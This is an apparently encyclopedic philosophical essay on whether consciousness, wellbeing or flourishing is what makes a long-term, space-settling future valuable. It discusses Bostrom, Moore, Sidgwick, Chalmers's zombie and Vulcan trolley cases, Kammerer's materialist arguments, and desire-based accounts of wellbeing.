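# Consciousness, flourishing and the value of the long-term future

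## A future with nobody there to experience it

Moral philosophers who study the value of the long-term future ask what would make the world go well or badly over thousands, millions or even billions of years, and how to compare one possible future with another. Suppose that civilisation survives the dangers of the coming centuries, grows enormously rich and capable, and settles other stars. Whether that would be a good outcome depends on what the riches are for, and people have proposed quite different answers: that somebody is conscious, that they enjoy themselves, that they live full lives and care for one another, that there are very many of them or many kinds of them, or that they are human. In everyday life these things mostly occur together, so we rarely need to choose between them, but a civilisation with enough control over its own minds and surroundings could have some without the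 others.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known description of an advanced society without consciousness. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined a society with technology far ahead of ours, full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has a wellbeing that counts morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". An outside observer who measured its economic output or scientific results would consider it a great success, but nobody would benefit from it. Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) outlines one route to a similar future, in which unchecked evolutionary competition keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but could eliminate every kind of being worth caring about.

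Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also describe this fear in *Losing the Future* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a region of space thousands of light years across where machinery encloses every star to harvest its energy and nobody is happy about it. They would prefer galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". The entities need not look human, but this hope involves a good deal more than their being conscious.

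The popular version of the idea comes from Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. R&D World (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he described a "tiny candle of consciousness" in a vast darkness that could easily go out, and gave this as the reason to settle other planets. The same idea is in SpaceX's corporate mission. Fortune (2026) quoted the aim "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars" from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that May. The slogan is about preserving and spreading consciousness, whatever the conscious beings do or feel, so a galaxy full of miserable beings would also fulfill it.

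### Consciousness, wellbeing and value

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A person smelling coffee is conscious in this sense and, as far as anyone can tell, a coffee machine is not. Philosophers call this "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from intelligence or self-knowledge. The distinction from intelligence matters a great deal for the Disneyland scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which they think played chess well without any subjective experience.

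Affective consciousness is experience that feels good or bad. A toothache is an example, and so is the relief when it stops. Looking at a beige wall is also an experience, but for most people it hardly feels good or bad. (The common word "sentience" blurs this difference, since some writers mean by it any experience whatever and others only the capacity for pleasure and pain.)

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A man who stays in a job he hates so that his children can study may do them a lot of good, but his own wellbeing is low. Moral status is mattering in moral decisions for one's own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a parked bicycle wrongs at most its owner. A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A train ticket to your sister's house is good because it gets you there, but most people would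 say the afternoon you spend with her is good in itself.

Three theories of wellbeing dominate the philosophical discussion. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. On the preference view, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. On the objective list view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement improve a life beyond the pleasure they bring. A novelist might die believing that her last book has failed, when thousands of people have read and loved it. A hedonist will count only her disappointment. A defender of the preference view can say that her life went better than she knew, because she wanted readers and had them, and a defender of the objective list view can count the book as an achievement.

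Flourishing ordinarily means living a full life with many kinds of good in it. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses "Flourishing", with a capital letter, to mean the expected value of the future if humanity survives, which is the average value of the ways things might then go, weighted by how likely each one is. A future could be superb in this technical sense without a single flourishing life in it, if the best things in the universe turned out not to be lives.

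### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who announces that consciousness is what matters about the future might mean any of three things.

- The necessity claim: nothing in a future is good for its own sake unless someone in it is conscious.
- The experience-only claim: how experiences feel is all that counts.
- The priority claim: the existence of flourishing conscious beings outweighs everything else at stake in the long-term future.

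People slide between these all the time, and an argument for one of them can easily pass as an argument for another.

The necessity claim makes consciousness a precondition for a future to be good. Write the goodness of a future as C × G, where C is 1 if anyone in it is conscious and 0 if nobody is, and G stands for all the good things it contains. Somebody who accepts the necessity claim must include C but can hold any view about what belongs in G. She can include knowledge, friendship, achievement and variety as well as pleasure, and the Disneyland still has a value of zero because C is 0. The experience-only claim is that only how experiences feel counts towards G. She can therefore consistently accept the necessity claim and reject the experience-only claim.

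Yudkowsky and Soares come very close to holding exactly that combination. A future in which nobody is conscious is, for them, a wasteland. But they would also regard it as an "incomprehensible tragedy", next to what might have been, if endless copies of the smallest brain capable of pleasure filled the galaxies and felt as much of it as possible forever, because the full and varied lives would be missing. Every one of those tiny brains is conscious and every one feels wonderful. Someone who believed the experience-only claim would have nothing to complain about. (Strictly, their position does not require the necessity claim. They could allow some small value to a waterfall that nobody ever sees. It fits comfortably with the claim all the same.)

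The experience-only claim does imply the necessity claim, because if only how experiences feel matters, then nothing matters where there are no experiences. Anyone who shows that a lifeless planet can be good for its own sake has therefore refuted both claims. Showing that friendship is worth something beyond the pleasure it gives refutes the experience-only claim but not the necessity claim.

The necessity claim, that nothing would matter without consciousness, does not imply the priority claim, that spreading consciousness matters most, although Musk's slogan makes it sound as if it does. The priority claim is a comparison, and if consciousness is the precondition of everything good, it is also the precondition of suffering. A person could therefore accept the necessity claim while thinking that preventing misery is more urgent than creating happy lives, or that once a few billion people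 are flourishing, further billions add very little. Someone could also reject the necessity claim because they think the unseen waterfall has a little value of its own, yet accept the priority claim because they think that value is trivial beside the lives at stake.

The priority claim is also narrow, since it compares only things at stake in the long-term future. Accepting it does not oblige anyone to lie, steal or neglect their children for the sake of that future. MacAskill says of his own project that a person can care how the future goes without being a consequentialist, that is, without believing that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its results. Special obligations to people alive now still count. MacAskill adds that the question does not presuppose objective moral facts either, since someone who doubts that there are any can still ask which futures they would prefer after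 careful reflection.

### How many lives there might be

The priority claim gets much of its force from large numbers, which have a physical basis. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, will ever reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) found that the boundary of the reachable region is currently 16.5 billion light years away in every direction. Using an estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, he calculated that the region holds around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain, and between 10²¹ (a one followed by 21 zeros) and 10²³ stars. The region contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently see. *A Map of the Universe*, an astrophysics paper, gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²¹ stars that our radio signals will ever pass,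 near the bottom of Ord's range.

Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit, though. It assumes travel at almost the speed of light and the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed, so spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or about 20 million galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "a few billion" galaxies within Earth's reach, which is roughly what Ord's figures would give for travel at half the speed of light.

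The best-known attempt to turn stars into lives is older and deals with a much smaller region. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own, and asked how many lives go unlived for every century that its settlement is delayed. His calculation has three inputs:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations per second.
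3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer, and simulating enough of a surrounding world for it to live in would not add much.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ human minds running at once. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10³⁸ lives lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also offers a more cautious estimate without digital minds, in which ten billion biological humans live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. In *Superintelligence*, he widened the region to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars and estimated totals for the whole future of around 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. For comparison, ten billion people on Earth for another billion years, living a hundred years each, would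 come to 10¹⁷ lives.

I would not rely on any of these exponents, and neither does Bostrom, who says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

He also doesn't conclude that we should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause or prevent would last years or decades. By his estimate, reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord makes a similar calculation about the quality of the future. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilisation does in each galaxy by just that fraction. If those figures are anywhere near right, it would be worth waiting a very long time to find out what a good future consists of.

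Bostrom argues that the numbers matter just as much to someone with a richer idea of a good life, including meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as they do to utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. His argument assumes only that one person's wellbeing does not count for less because many other happy people exist, and that a good does not lose value merely by coming later. He is willing to loosen even these assumptions, provided that some significant part of the good keeps adding up as the population grows. A critic should challenge that last condition, because on a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, 10³⁸ excellent lives might be barely better than 10²³. And people who think that our duties are mainly to those who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, will not count lives that never begin as a loss. Bostrom grants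 that, for them, extinction would be terrible chiefly because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive.

The cautious figure and the large one differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the whole difference depends on an assumption about digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumes that a machine performing the operations of a human brain, with a simulated world around it, would have experiences like ours. Planning for biological settlers instead is a hard way to avoid this assumption, because journeys between galaxies take millions of years and Ord expects them to be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Each star could support 10²⁵ people if Bostrom is right about the machines, but if he is wrong, a civilisation that used its stars to run simulated lives would have built the Disneyland with no children, a world nobody experiences, and might have no way of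 noticing.

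## Whether anything can be good where nobody is conscious

According to the necessity claim, a civilisation that made this mistake would have lost everything of value. Its simulated cities and libraries would have no final value, because nobody would live in the cities or read the books. Many people find this obvious, but the claim has had serious opponents for more than a century. Some think an empty world could be good in itself. Others think a being without any experiences could still have a life that goes well or badly. If they are right, the civilisation might still contain beings who benefit from it.

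### Worlds that nobody will ever see

The classic defence of the claim that nothing is good without consciousness comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*. He supposed that the ultimate good is some kind of life, and asked what makes that life good. Eating, resting and moving keep a body alive, but considered purely as physical events they are complicated movements of particles. Sidgwick could not see how anyone could rationally want particles to move one way rather than another, or to keep moving for longer, as an end in itself. He concluded that whatever makes human life good must belong to its mental side, which he equated with consciousness. Some consciousness is painful, so the ultimate good could only be what he called "Desirable Consciousness".

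One consequence is that survival by itself is worth nothing. Sidgwick rejected the view, which some of his contemporaries had borrowed from zoology, that an organism does well to the extent that it tends to preserve itself or its species. If all life were as undesirable as certain stretches of his own had been, he argued, anything that preserved it would be thoroughly bad. He saw nothing desirable in the mere existence of human bodies, even if they lasted for ever, and presumably he would have seen nothing desirable in the mere fact that a civilisation had settled a great many stars.

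Some goods seem to lie partly outside the mind. A woman may want to know the truth about her marriage even though she expects it to hurt. Sidgwick saw that what such a person wants can't be the experience of knowing. If she later learned that she had been wrong, she would think she had chosen badly, although the experience itself would have been just the same. She wants a relation between her mind and the facts. He thought the same about people who choose freedom in poverty over comfortable servitude. But when he asked himself whether such a relation is worth having apart from the consciousness that accompanies it and results from it, Sidgwick judged that it is not, and he invited his readers to consult their own intuitions. (He also held that the desirable part of consciousness is pleasure, but one can accept the argument so far without agreeing to that.)

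Sidgwick thought it obvious that nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody ever lives in or sees. The first has everything they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in such good proportion that each thing adds to the beauty of the rest. The second is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing more useful, we would have a duty to produce it. He admitted that it would be better still with people in it to enjoy its beauty. His argument needs only one imaginable case in which unseen beauty is better than unseen ugliness, because a single exception refutes a claim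 about everything good.

But we can't compare the two worlds without picturing them, and picturing a sunset is a little like seeing one, so our preference may be a reaction to the pictures. Two clouds of interstellar gas might look equally dull to us, even though creatures with quite different senses, who never in fact evolve, would have found one beautiful and the other revolting. It is much harder to care which of these clouds exists. Moore's own account of beauty makes the problem worse. As Thomas Hurka explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore defined the beautiful as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. On that definition, we call an unseen mountain beautiful because it would be good for somebody to admire it, and it's unclear why that should make the mountain valuable if nobody can ever admire it.

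Moore, the best-known opponent of the necessity claim, more or less accepted it nine years after attacking it. In *Ethics* (1912), he cautiously wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems to be bad in itself unless it contains feeling. If so, the heap of filth isn't bad, and neither world is better than the other.

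Moore had another answer to Sidgwick, which his change of mind didn't affect. Sidgwick had argued that because a world without pleasure would have no value, pleasure must be the only good. Moore replied that this doesn't follow, since a whole can be worth more than its parts would be worth separately, which he called the principle of organic unities. In Hurka's notation, the total value when somebody admires a beautiful thing that exists is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the value of the admiration whether or not the thing exists, *b* is the value of the beautiful thing alone, and *c* is the extra value that arises when the two occur together.

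Suppose, with made-up numbers, that admiring an imaginary waterfall is worth 2, a real waterfall nobody sees is worth 0, and admiring a real waterfall is worth 10. Then *c* is 8, so the real waterfall adds 8 even though it is worth nothing by itself. Someone who accepts these numbers can agree with Sidgwick that nothing is good without consciousness and still deny that experience is all that counts.

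Now imagine machines that feel nothing and spend a billion years composing music, proving theorems and planting forests across the galaxy. For Sidgwick, all of it is worthless unless somebody conscious eventually turns up. The Moore of 1903 would give some credit for the music and the forests, so far as they are beautiful. He would give very little for the theorems, because he thought knowledge had little or no value apart from its part in appreciating beautiful things that exist. The Moore of 1912 would probably give no credit for any of it. (A real forest also has animals in it, some of which are probably conscious, so the example only works for forests of plants and microbes.)

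Accepting the earlier Moore's view that unseen beauty has value would not change anyone's priorities very much. On a linear view, a little value per planet could add up across Ord's 20 billion galaxies, so enough unseen beauty might in principle outweigh a small inhabited world. Moore avoided this result by holding that we could always do something for conscious beings that matters more than mere beauty, so unseen beauty would decide a choice only if nothing better were attainable.

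### Zombies on the tracks

Sidgwick considered two candidates for what is good about life, bodily movement and consciousness. The machines that compose and prove theorems don't fit easily into either category. They remember things, make plans and pursue goals, so describing them only as moving particles would leave out a great deal, but they experience nothing. To find out whether this sort of inner life has any value, we can imagine a being that is as much like us as possible except that it isn't conscious. Philosophers call it a philosophical zombie. It goes to work, tells jokes and complains of headaches, all without experiencing anything. Some philosophers define a zombie as an exact physical copy of a human being, but a thought experiment about value needs only an unconscious system that is as close to a human as such a system can be.

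In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes cases in which zombies are in the path of a runaway trolley. You must choose which of two tracks it takes, ignoring any effects on anyone else.

- One track has a human on it and the other has a zombie. Chalmers strongly judges that you should save the human. Someone who thinks both choices are equally good must believe that consciousness makes no difference beyond what the human and the zombie have in common.
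- One track has a human and the other has five zombies. Chalmers would still save the human, though he is less sure, and he reports that this answer is common but not universal.
- One track has a chicken, which is conscious, and the other has a whole planet of humanoid zombies. Here people divide widely, and Chalmers calls his own intuitions quite unclear.

If you would save one human rather than five zombies, and the value of lives adds up, you must think a zombie matters less than a fifth as much as a human. You could still think it matters a tenth or a hundredth as much. Only the chicken case tests whether zombies matter at all, because if they matter even slightly, a planet of them should outweigh one chicken. Chalmers is not confident about that case, so his confident verdicts support the claim that consciousness matters a great deal, but not the claim that nothing matters without it.

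In practice he would kill the chicken. He is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he isn't sure enough to let a planet of them die. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. At those odds, a planet of eight billion zombies would be worth eight million chickens in expectation. He also thinks intelligence, rationality and agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness. Many environmental ethicists believe that trees matter for their own sake, and if a tree can, presumably a zombie can too.

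We have some reason to distrust all of these verdicts, because it is hard to keep in mind what a zombie would be like. The one tied to the track would beg for its life, and it might have promised to collect its daughter from school. Readers who picture a mannequin instead will find it easy to let the trolley run. But readers who picture the begging vividly may start imagining a conscious person, in which case their sympathy is not evidence about zombies.

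Even a person who thinks zombies matter somewhat has good reason to prefer a civilisation of happy, conscious members to an unconscious one of the same size and with the same achievements. This is the easiest comparison, and the most useful for someone choosing what sort of future to build. Chalmers's uncertainty matters more for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch off an unconscious civilisation that already existed, or how to weigh an enormous unconscious civilisation against a small population that can feel.

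### Why consciousness might make the difference

A verdict about trolleys is more convincing if something explains it. Chalmers suggests that a being has moral status if and only if things can be good or bad for it, and that this is possible if and only if the being is conscious. He then has to explain why wellbeing should require consciousness.

Hedonists have a simple answer, because on their view a being without experiences has no wellbeing. But Chalmers rejects hedonism, since two people with the same experiences can differ in wellbeing if only one of them is deceived. Once knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires count as well, it is harder to explain why a being without consciousness would have no wellbeing. Much of what people know and want isn't conscious at any given moment. In dreamless sleep, you still know your sister's name and still want her to recover from her illness. If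 an unconscious desire can count towards your wellbeing, we need a reason why it couldn't count towards a zombie's.

One could reply that only a conscious being can have desires or knowledge, even unconscious ones. Chalmers thinks this reply requires contestable views about the mind, and he prefers to say that consciousness *enables* the value of the other goods. In his view, things are "genuinely meaningful and so genuinely valuable" only to a conscious being. A friend's loyalty may improve your life by much more than the pleasant feeling it gives you, even when you are not thinking about it, but it can improve your life only because things can mean something to you. This is the role C played in the formula C × G.

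He adds, as an optional part of the explanation, that consciousness acquaints us with things. A conscious being is directly aware of something, if only its own sensations, whereas nothing is anything *to* a zombie. He calls the whole explanation speculative and leaves open the possibility that forests and zombies have a partial kind of wellbeing that isn't anything to them. Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) defends a firmer version, arguing that being conscious is what makes something capable of having wellbeing.

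Even if this is right, it doesn't establish the whole necessity claim. Chalmers and Lee are explaining what it takes for something to be good *for* someone, whereas Moore thought his beautiful world was good without being good for anyone. Getting from "no wellbeing without consciousness" to "nothing good without consciousness" requires the further premise that whatever is good is good for somebody. Many people find that premise plausible, and Moore's 1912 retreat fits with it, but an environmental ethicist who values wild places for their own sake will reject it.

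Joshua Shepherd challenges this more directly in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*. People who think moral status depends on pleasure and pain can explain why consciousness matters, because the badness of pain is part of how it feels. Chalmers can't rely on that explanation, since he thinks conscious beings who felt neither pleasure nor pain would matter too. If those beings matter because they reason, plan and care about projects, zombies may matter too, since they can reason and plan, and arguably do something like caring. Shepherd also questions whether the richness of their experience could explain why they matter. An experience of only faint brightness seems to him worthless, and it is hard to see how adding a faint sound, a touch and other equally worthless experiences would eventually produce something valuable.

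Shepherd considers the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposal that a being's moral status rises when it registers in experience the events that help or thwart its interests. But a zombie can also register that a plan has failed. It will update its beliefs, abandon the plan and tell others that the plan failed. One might reply, using Moore's idea of organic unities, that an interest and awareness have value together even though neither has any alone. Shepherd finds this implausible because zombies can register their interests too. He thinks that anyone who gives up on pleasure and pain as the basis of moral status has some reason to give up on consciousness as well.

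Chalmers can answer that when a zombie registers a failure, the failure isn't present to anyone. Every theory of value has to stop explaining somewhere, and stopping here is not unreasonable. But this answer won't persuade someone who already doubted the necessity claim, because "it has to be present to somebody" nearly restates that claim.

### Wellbeing from desires alone

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who study AI, argued in 2023 that a being could have wellbeing because of its beliefs and desires, whether or not it is conscious. An argument of this kind needs four premises:

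1. Having a desire doesn't depend on being conscious. It is enough to have a representation of a goal that guides behaviour in the right way, together with beliefs about how to reach the goal.
2. Some systems that are not conscious have desires in this sense.
3. A being's life goes better when it gets what it wants and worse when it doesn't.
4. If a being's life can go better or worse, the being has moral status.

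The first premise, the one about consciousness, is fairly modest. It separates desire from consciousness without taking a position on what consciousness is. A person could accept it whether they believe that consciousness is a physical process in the brain or that it belongs to an immaterial soul.

The third premise is the preference view, applied to everything that has desires. It gets some support from cases like the novelist who never learned that her last book had found its readers. If satisfying a desire can improve a life without entering anyone's experience, one can ask why the desire has to belong to someone with experiences. A supporter of the necessity claim can reply that the novelist at least cared about her readers and felt something about them while she lived.

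Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires, but he rejects the third premise. He has the intuition that desires are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but no such intuition about a zombie with the same desires. He describes his views on zombies as unsettled. In an earlier paper, *Speciesism and Sentientism*, Andrew Lee (2022) considered whether treating zombies this way is a prejudice, like favouring one's own species. He argued that the cases differ because some non-human animals clearly have interests and no unconscious thing clearly does. A defender of the preference view would reply that the dispute is about whether unconscious things have interests.

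Neil Levy (2020) reaches a similar position in *It Might Not Matter Very Much Whether Insects Are Conscious*. He recommends dropping the assumption that moral status requires consciousness, since other mental states can account for much of an animal's moral status. This is attractive in practice because it is often easier to find out whether an animal wants something than whether it is conscious.

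The drawback is that moral status becomes much easier to have. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda by a group of Oxford philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, notes that if such thin desires are enough, some existing AI systems may well have moral status already. If consciousness is needed, it is doubtful that any do. Some readers will accept that existing systems may have moral status, while others will take this as a reason to think that one of the premises is false. By the third premise, a program that wants only to keep a counter at seven, and always succeeds, would have an entirely successful life, and a trillion such programs could run on very little hardware. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's supporters could require richer desires, but they would then have to explain what makes a desire rich enough without mentioning how anything feels.

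If all four premises are true, the unconscious machines that compose music and prove theorems have made themselves a good future, provided that they wanted to do these things. Their future could also be terrible if many of their desires were frustrated, even though nobody would feel the frustration. Sidgwick would regard both futures as neither good nor bad.

### If consciousness is an ordinary physical process

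The remaining arguments start from materialism, the view that minds are nothing over and above physical processes. Their conclusion is that the line between conscious and unconscious beings will look less important once we understand what consciousness is. They aren't meant to show that zombies are as good as we are.

One version comes from Geoffrey Lee (not the Andrew Lee of the previous arguments). In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2018), he imagines aliens whose inner states do for them what consciousness does for us, without being quite the same thing. Suppose that human consciousness is one particular way of processing information, and that the aliens process information in a similar way. They report on their inner states, remember them and seek them out or avoid them, but the process is different enough that our word "consciousness" doesn't apply to it. If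 both processes are ordinary physical ones, it is hard to see why ours would matter enormously and theirs not at all. The argument assumes that materialism is true and that there is no deep natural division between us and the aliens. Someone who thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical can resist it by insisting that either there is something it is like to be one of these aliens or there isn't.

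Taken literally, the conclusion contradicts the necessity claim, since a galaxy full of flourishing aliens would be good although nobody in it was conscious. But it gives little reason to think the Disneyland would be good. The aliens matter, if they do, because they have something very like consciousness. The necessity claim could be amended to require "consciousness, or something close enough" and keep most of its appeal.

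In *Ethics Without Sentience*, François Kammerer (2022) argues for a much more radical conclusion, that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. He begins by admitting how important it seems. Under anaesthesia, a patient's brain may enter states quite similar to those of pain, but we hardly worry about these states if we are sure that the patient feels nothing. People have often been wrong about ethics, as most ancient Greeks seem to have been about slavery, but when we pay attention to our own pain, its badness seems beyond doubt. Kammerer thinks this apparent importance has led philosophers to treat consciousness as people once treated the will of God, agreeing that everything depends on it but disagreeing about what it is, who has it and why it should matter.

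His argument starts from the premise that materialism is true. But when we examine our own consciousness, it doesn't seem to be a material process, and philosophers have offered strong arguments that it can't be one. A materialist must therefore conclude either that consciousness only seems to exist, a view called strong illusionism, or that it exists as a physical process and is quite unlike what it seems to be.

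The first option is that nothing is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if this is true and some things have moral status, consciousness can't be necessary for moral status. A strong illusionist who kept the necessity claim would have to set C at zero for the present and every possible future, and conclude that nothing has ever been good. But very few people are strong illusionists, and someone who is certain that her toothache hurts may reasonably take that as evidence against the theory.

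Kammerer has two arguments on the second option. The first concerns introspection, our ability to observe our own minds. Introspection is our main reason for believing that pain is bad because of how it feels. If materialism is true, introspection already misleads us about consciousness by making it seem non-physical. Kammerer infers that we shouldn't trust it about value either. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Leonard Dung (2024) replies that materialism gives us no reason to expect introspection to be unreliable on this point.

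Dung's reply has some force. People knew that fire burns during the thousands of years when they were wrong about what it is. But the badness of pain seems to lie in the feeling itself, and according to Kammerer, introspection is wrong about the nature of that feeling. Mistakes about what pain is and whether it is bad may therefore be harder to separate than the equivalent mistakes about fire. Dung also supports the importance of consciousness by comparing cases, such as an operation with and without anaesthetic. But our judgments about these cases may simply rest on introspecting our own pains, and if so, the comparisons don't help.

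Kammerer's second argument is about cases in which there is no fact of the matter. Dung sets it out in three premises:

1. For a wide range of beings, there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
2. If moral status depends on consciousness, there is then no fact about whether those beings have moral status.
3. But it is not true, for a wide range of beings, that there is no fact about whether they have moral status.

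It follows that moral status does not depend on consciousness. The first premise is the surprising one. Suppose one leading theory is right that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many other systems, such as memory, speech and planning. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical. The word "consciousness" gets its meaning from what we notice in our own case, and nothing in our own case settles how similar the rabbit's process has to be to count as conscious. On this view, there is no fact about whether the rabbit is conscious, just as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

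Kammerer argues that materialists can't rely on natural kinds to settle what "consciousness" refers to, because there are too many to choose from. The word might refer to broadcasting wherever it occurs, if broadcasting is a natural kind, as gold is. But it might instead refer to the particular brain process that carries out the broadcasting in humans. The two always occur together in humans, so nothing fixes which of them we mean.

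The second premise requires the strong view that only consciousness gives a being moral status. If agency or desire also counts, a rabbit could have a definite moral status even if there were no fact about whether it was conscious. Consciousness would then matter less to moral status than its defenders want. The third premise relies on the idea that our obligations can't depend on how we decide to use a word. Dung objects that the lack of facts is less widespread than the argument assumes. He argues that materialists have to accept some unclear cases, but only a limited number, and that consciousness can still have an important role if some cases are unclear. That seems right as far as it goes. There may be no precise moment at which someone waking from an anaesthetic becomes conscious, but it is still very important that the surgery ends before they are awake.

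In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) finds three flaws in Dung's reply and maintains that the special importance of consciousness is "still very much under threat". His own view faces a similar difficulty, because it is no clearer where desire begins than where consciousness does. Many things fall between a thermostat, which has no desires, and a dog, which does. He partly anticipates this by advising against looking for some other property that would divide all creatures into those that matter and those that don't. If moral status has no sharp boundary, unclear cases of desire are less of a problem for his view.

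The disagreement about unclear cases matters more for the far future than for rabbits. A digital mind might broadcast information as a human brain does, but without the brain processes that do this in us. If Kammerer is right about what the word "conscious" refers to, there is no fact about whether that mind is conscious, so scientific research could never settle the question. A supporter of the necessity claim could not then say whether Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives would be the best future imaginable or one with no value. A cautious civilisation could avoid the problem by creating only minds that count as conscious on every reasonable interpretation, such as biological ones. By Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster, that would leave it with one life for every 10¹⁵ it could have had.

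## Conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor pain

Even if we could tell which digital minds were conscious, we would still have to ask what kind of consciousness a good future needs. A mind could in principle have only neutral experiences, such as noticing that a door is open or following a step in a proof. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged which beings matter morally by asking "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer and many others have agreed that a being without affective consciousness has no interests for us to consider. Chalmers is inclined to think that moral status requires consciousness, but he finds it nearly obvious that it doesn't require affective consciousness.

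Chalmers's test case is the philosophical Vulcan, named after the seemingly unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but has no affective consciousness, so it never enjoys or dreads anything. It still has goals, such as advancing science or helping those around it, and it pursues them because it judges them important. *Star Trek*'s own Vulcans, including Mr Spock, don't qualify, because they have emotions and have learned to control them. Chalmers knows of no human who qualifies either. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

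Vulcans are harder to imagine than they look. The philosopher Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, points out that we have to take away more than aches and tastes. An injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed his whole body can still be pleased that he survived, and a Vulcan couldn't be. When an experiment confirms a Vulcan physicist's prediction after forty years, she notes that it was correct and goes on to the next problem, without satisfaction or relief. (If every experience had some pleasant or unpleasant tinge, Vulcans would be impossible and there would be nothing to argue about. Chalmers replies that a good deal of ordinary seeing and thinking appears to be neutral, and that the standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states.)

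Chalmers puts Vulcans on the trolley tracks in place of the zombies, and this time he thinks we should not kill five of them to save one human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive. In a choice between one human and one Vulcan, he allows that feelings might decide it, for instance if the human had a joyful life ahead. But he considers killing a Vulcan roughly as bad as killing a human.

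These cases alone don't show that Vulcans matter about as much as humans. If lives add up, refusing to sacrifice five Vulcans for one human implies only that a Vulcan matters at least a fifth as much as a human, and the case of the hour's drive shows only that a Vulcan matters more than an hour of somebody's time. Chalmers reaches rough equality by also judging that Vulcan lives matter in much the same way as ours. He still calls a Vulcan's experience greatly impoverished, would not choose to become one, and doesn't claim that their lives are as good as ours.

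For readers who don't share these reactions, Chalmers has an argument about an imagined woman whose best days feel very slightly pleasant and whose worst days feel very slightly unpleasant. If she matters as much as everyone else, it would be odd for a being almost identical to her, but with no feelings at all, to matter far less. If she matters only a fraction as much, real people with muted feelings presumably matter much less than excitable ones, which Chalmers thinks is obviously false and monstrous.

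A defender of Bentham's test can accept that she matters fully and deny that this is odd, because she has something at stake in how her life goes, however little, and a Vulcan has nothing. Chalmers can hardly object to all sharp steps in moral status, because he is inclined to put one between a zombie and a being with extremely faint conscious thoughts. His argument makes it awkward to say that moral status depends on feeling, but it may be just as awkward to say that it depends on consciousness.

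### Whether anything can be good for a Vulcan

Smithies finds the trolley verdicts intuitive but doubts that they are about moral status. He says it would also be monstrous to destroy a beautiful rainforest for one's own convenience, even though a rainforest has no wellbeing. In his view, the rainforest matters because it affects beings that do have wellbeing. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else.

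Smithies also argues directly that Vulcans have no wellbeing, from two premises:

1. A being has wellbeing only if it has desires, or other favourable attitudes, that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in the things it wants for their own sake.

Vulcans can't feel pleasure, so it follows that nothing is good or bad for them.

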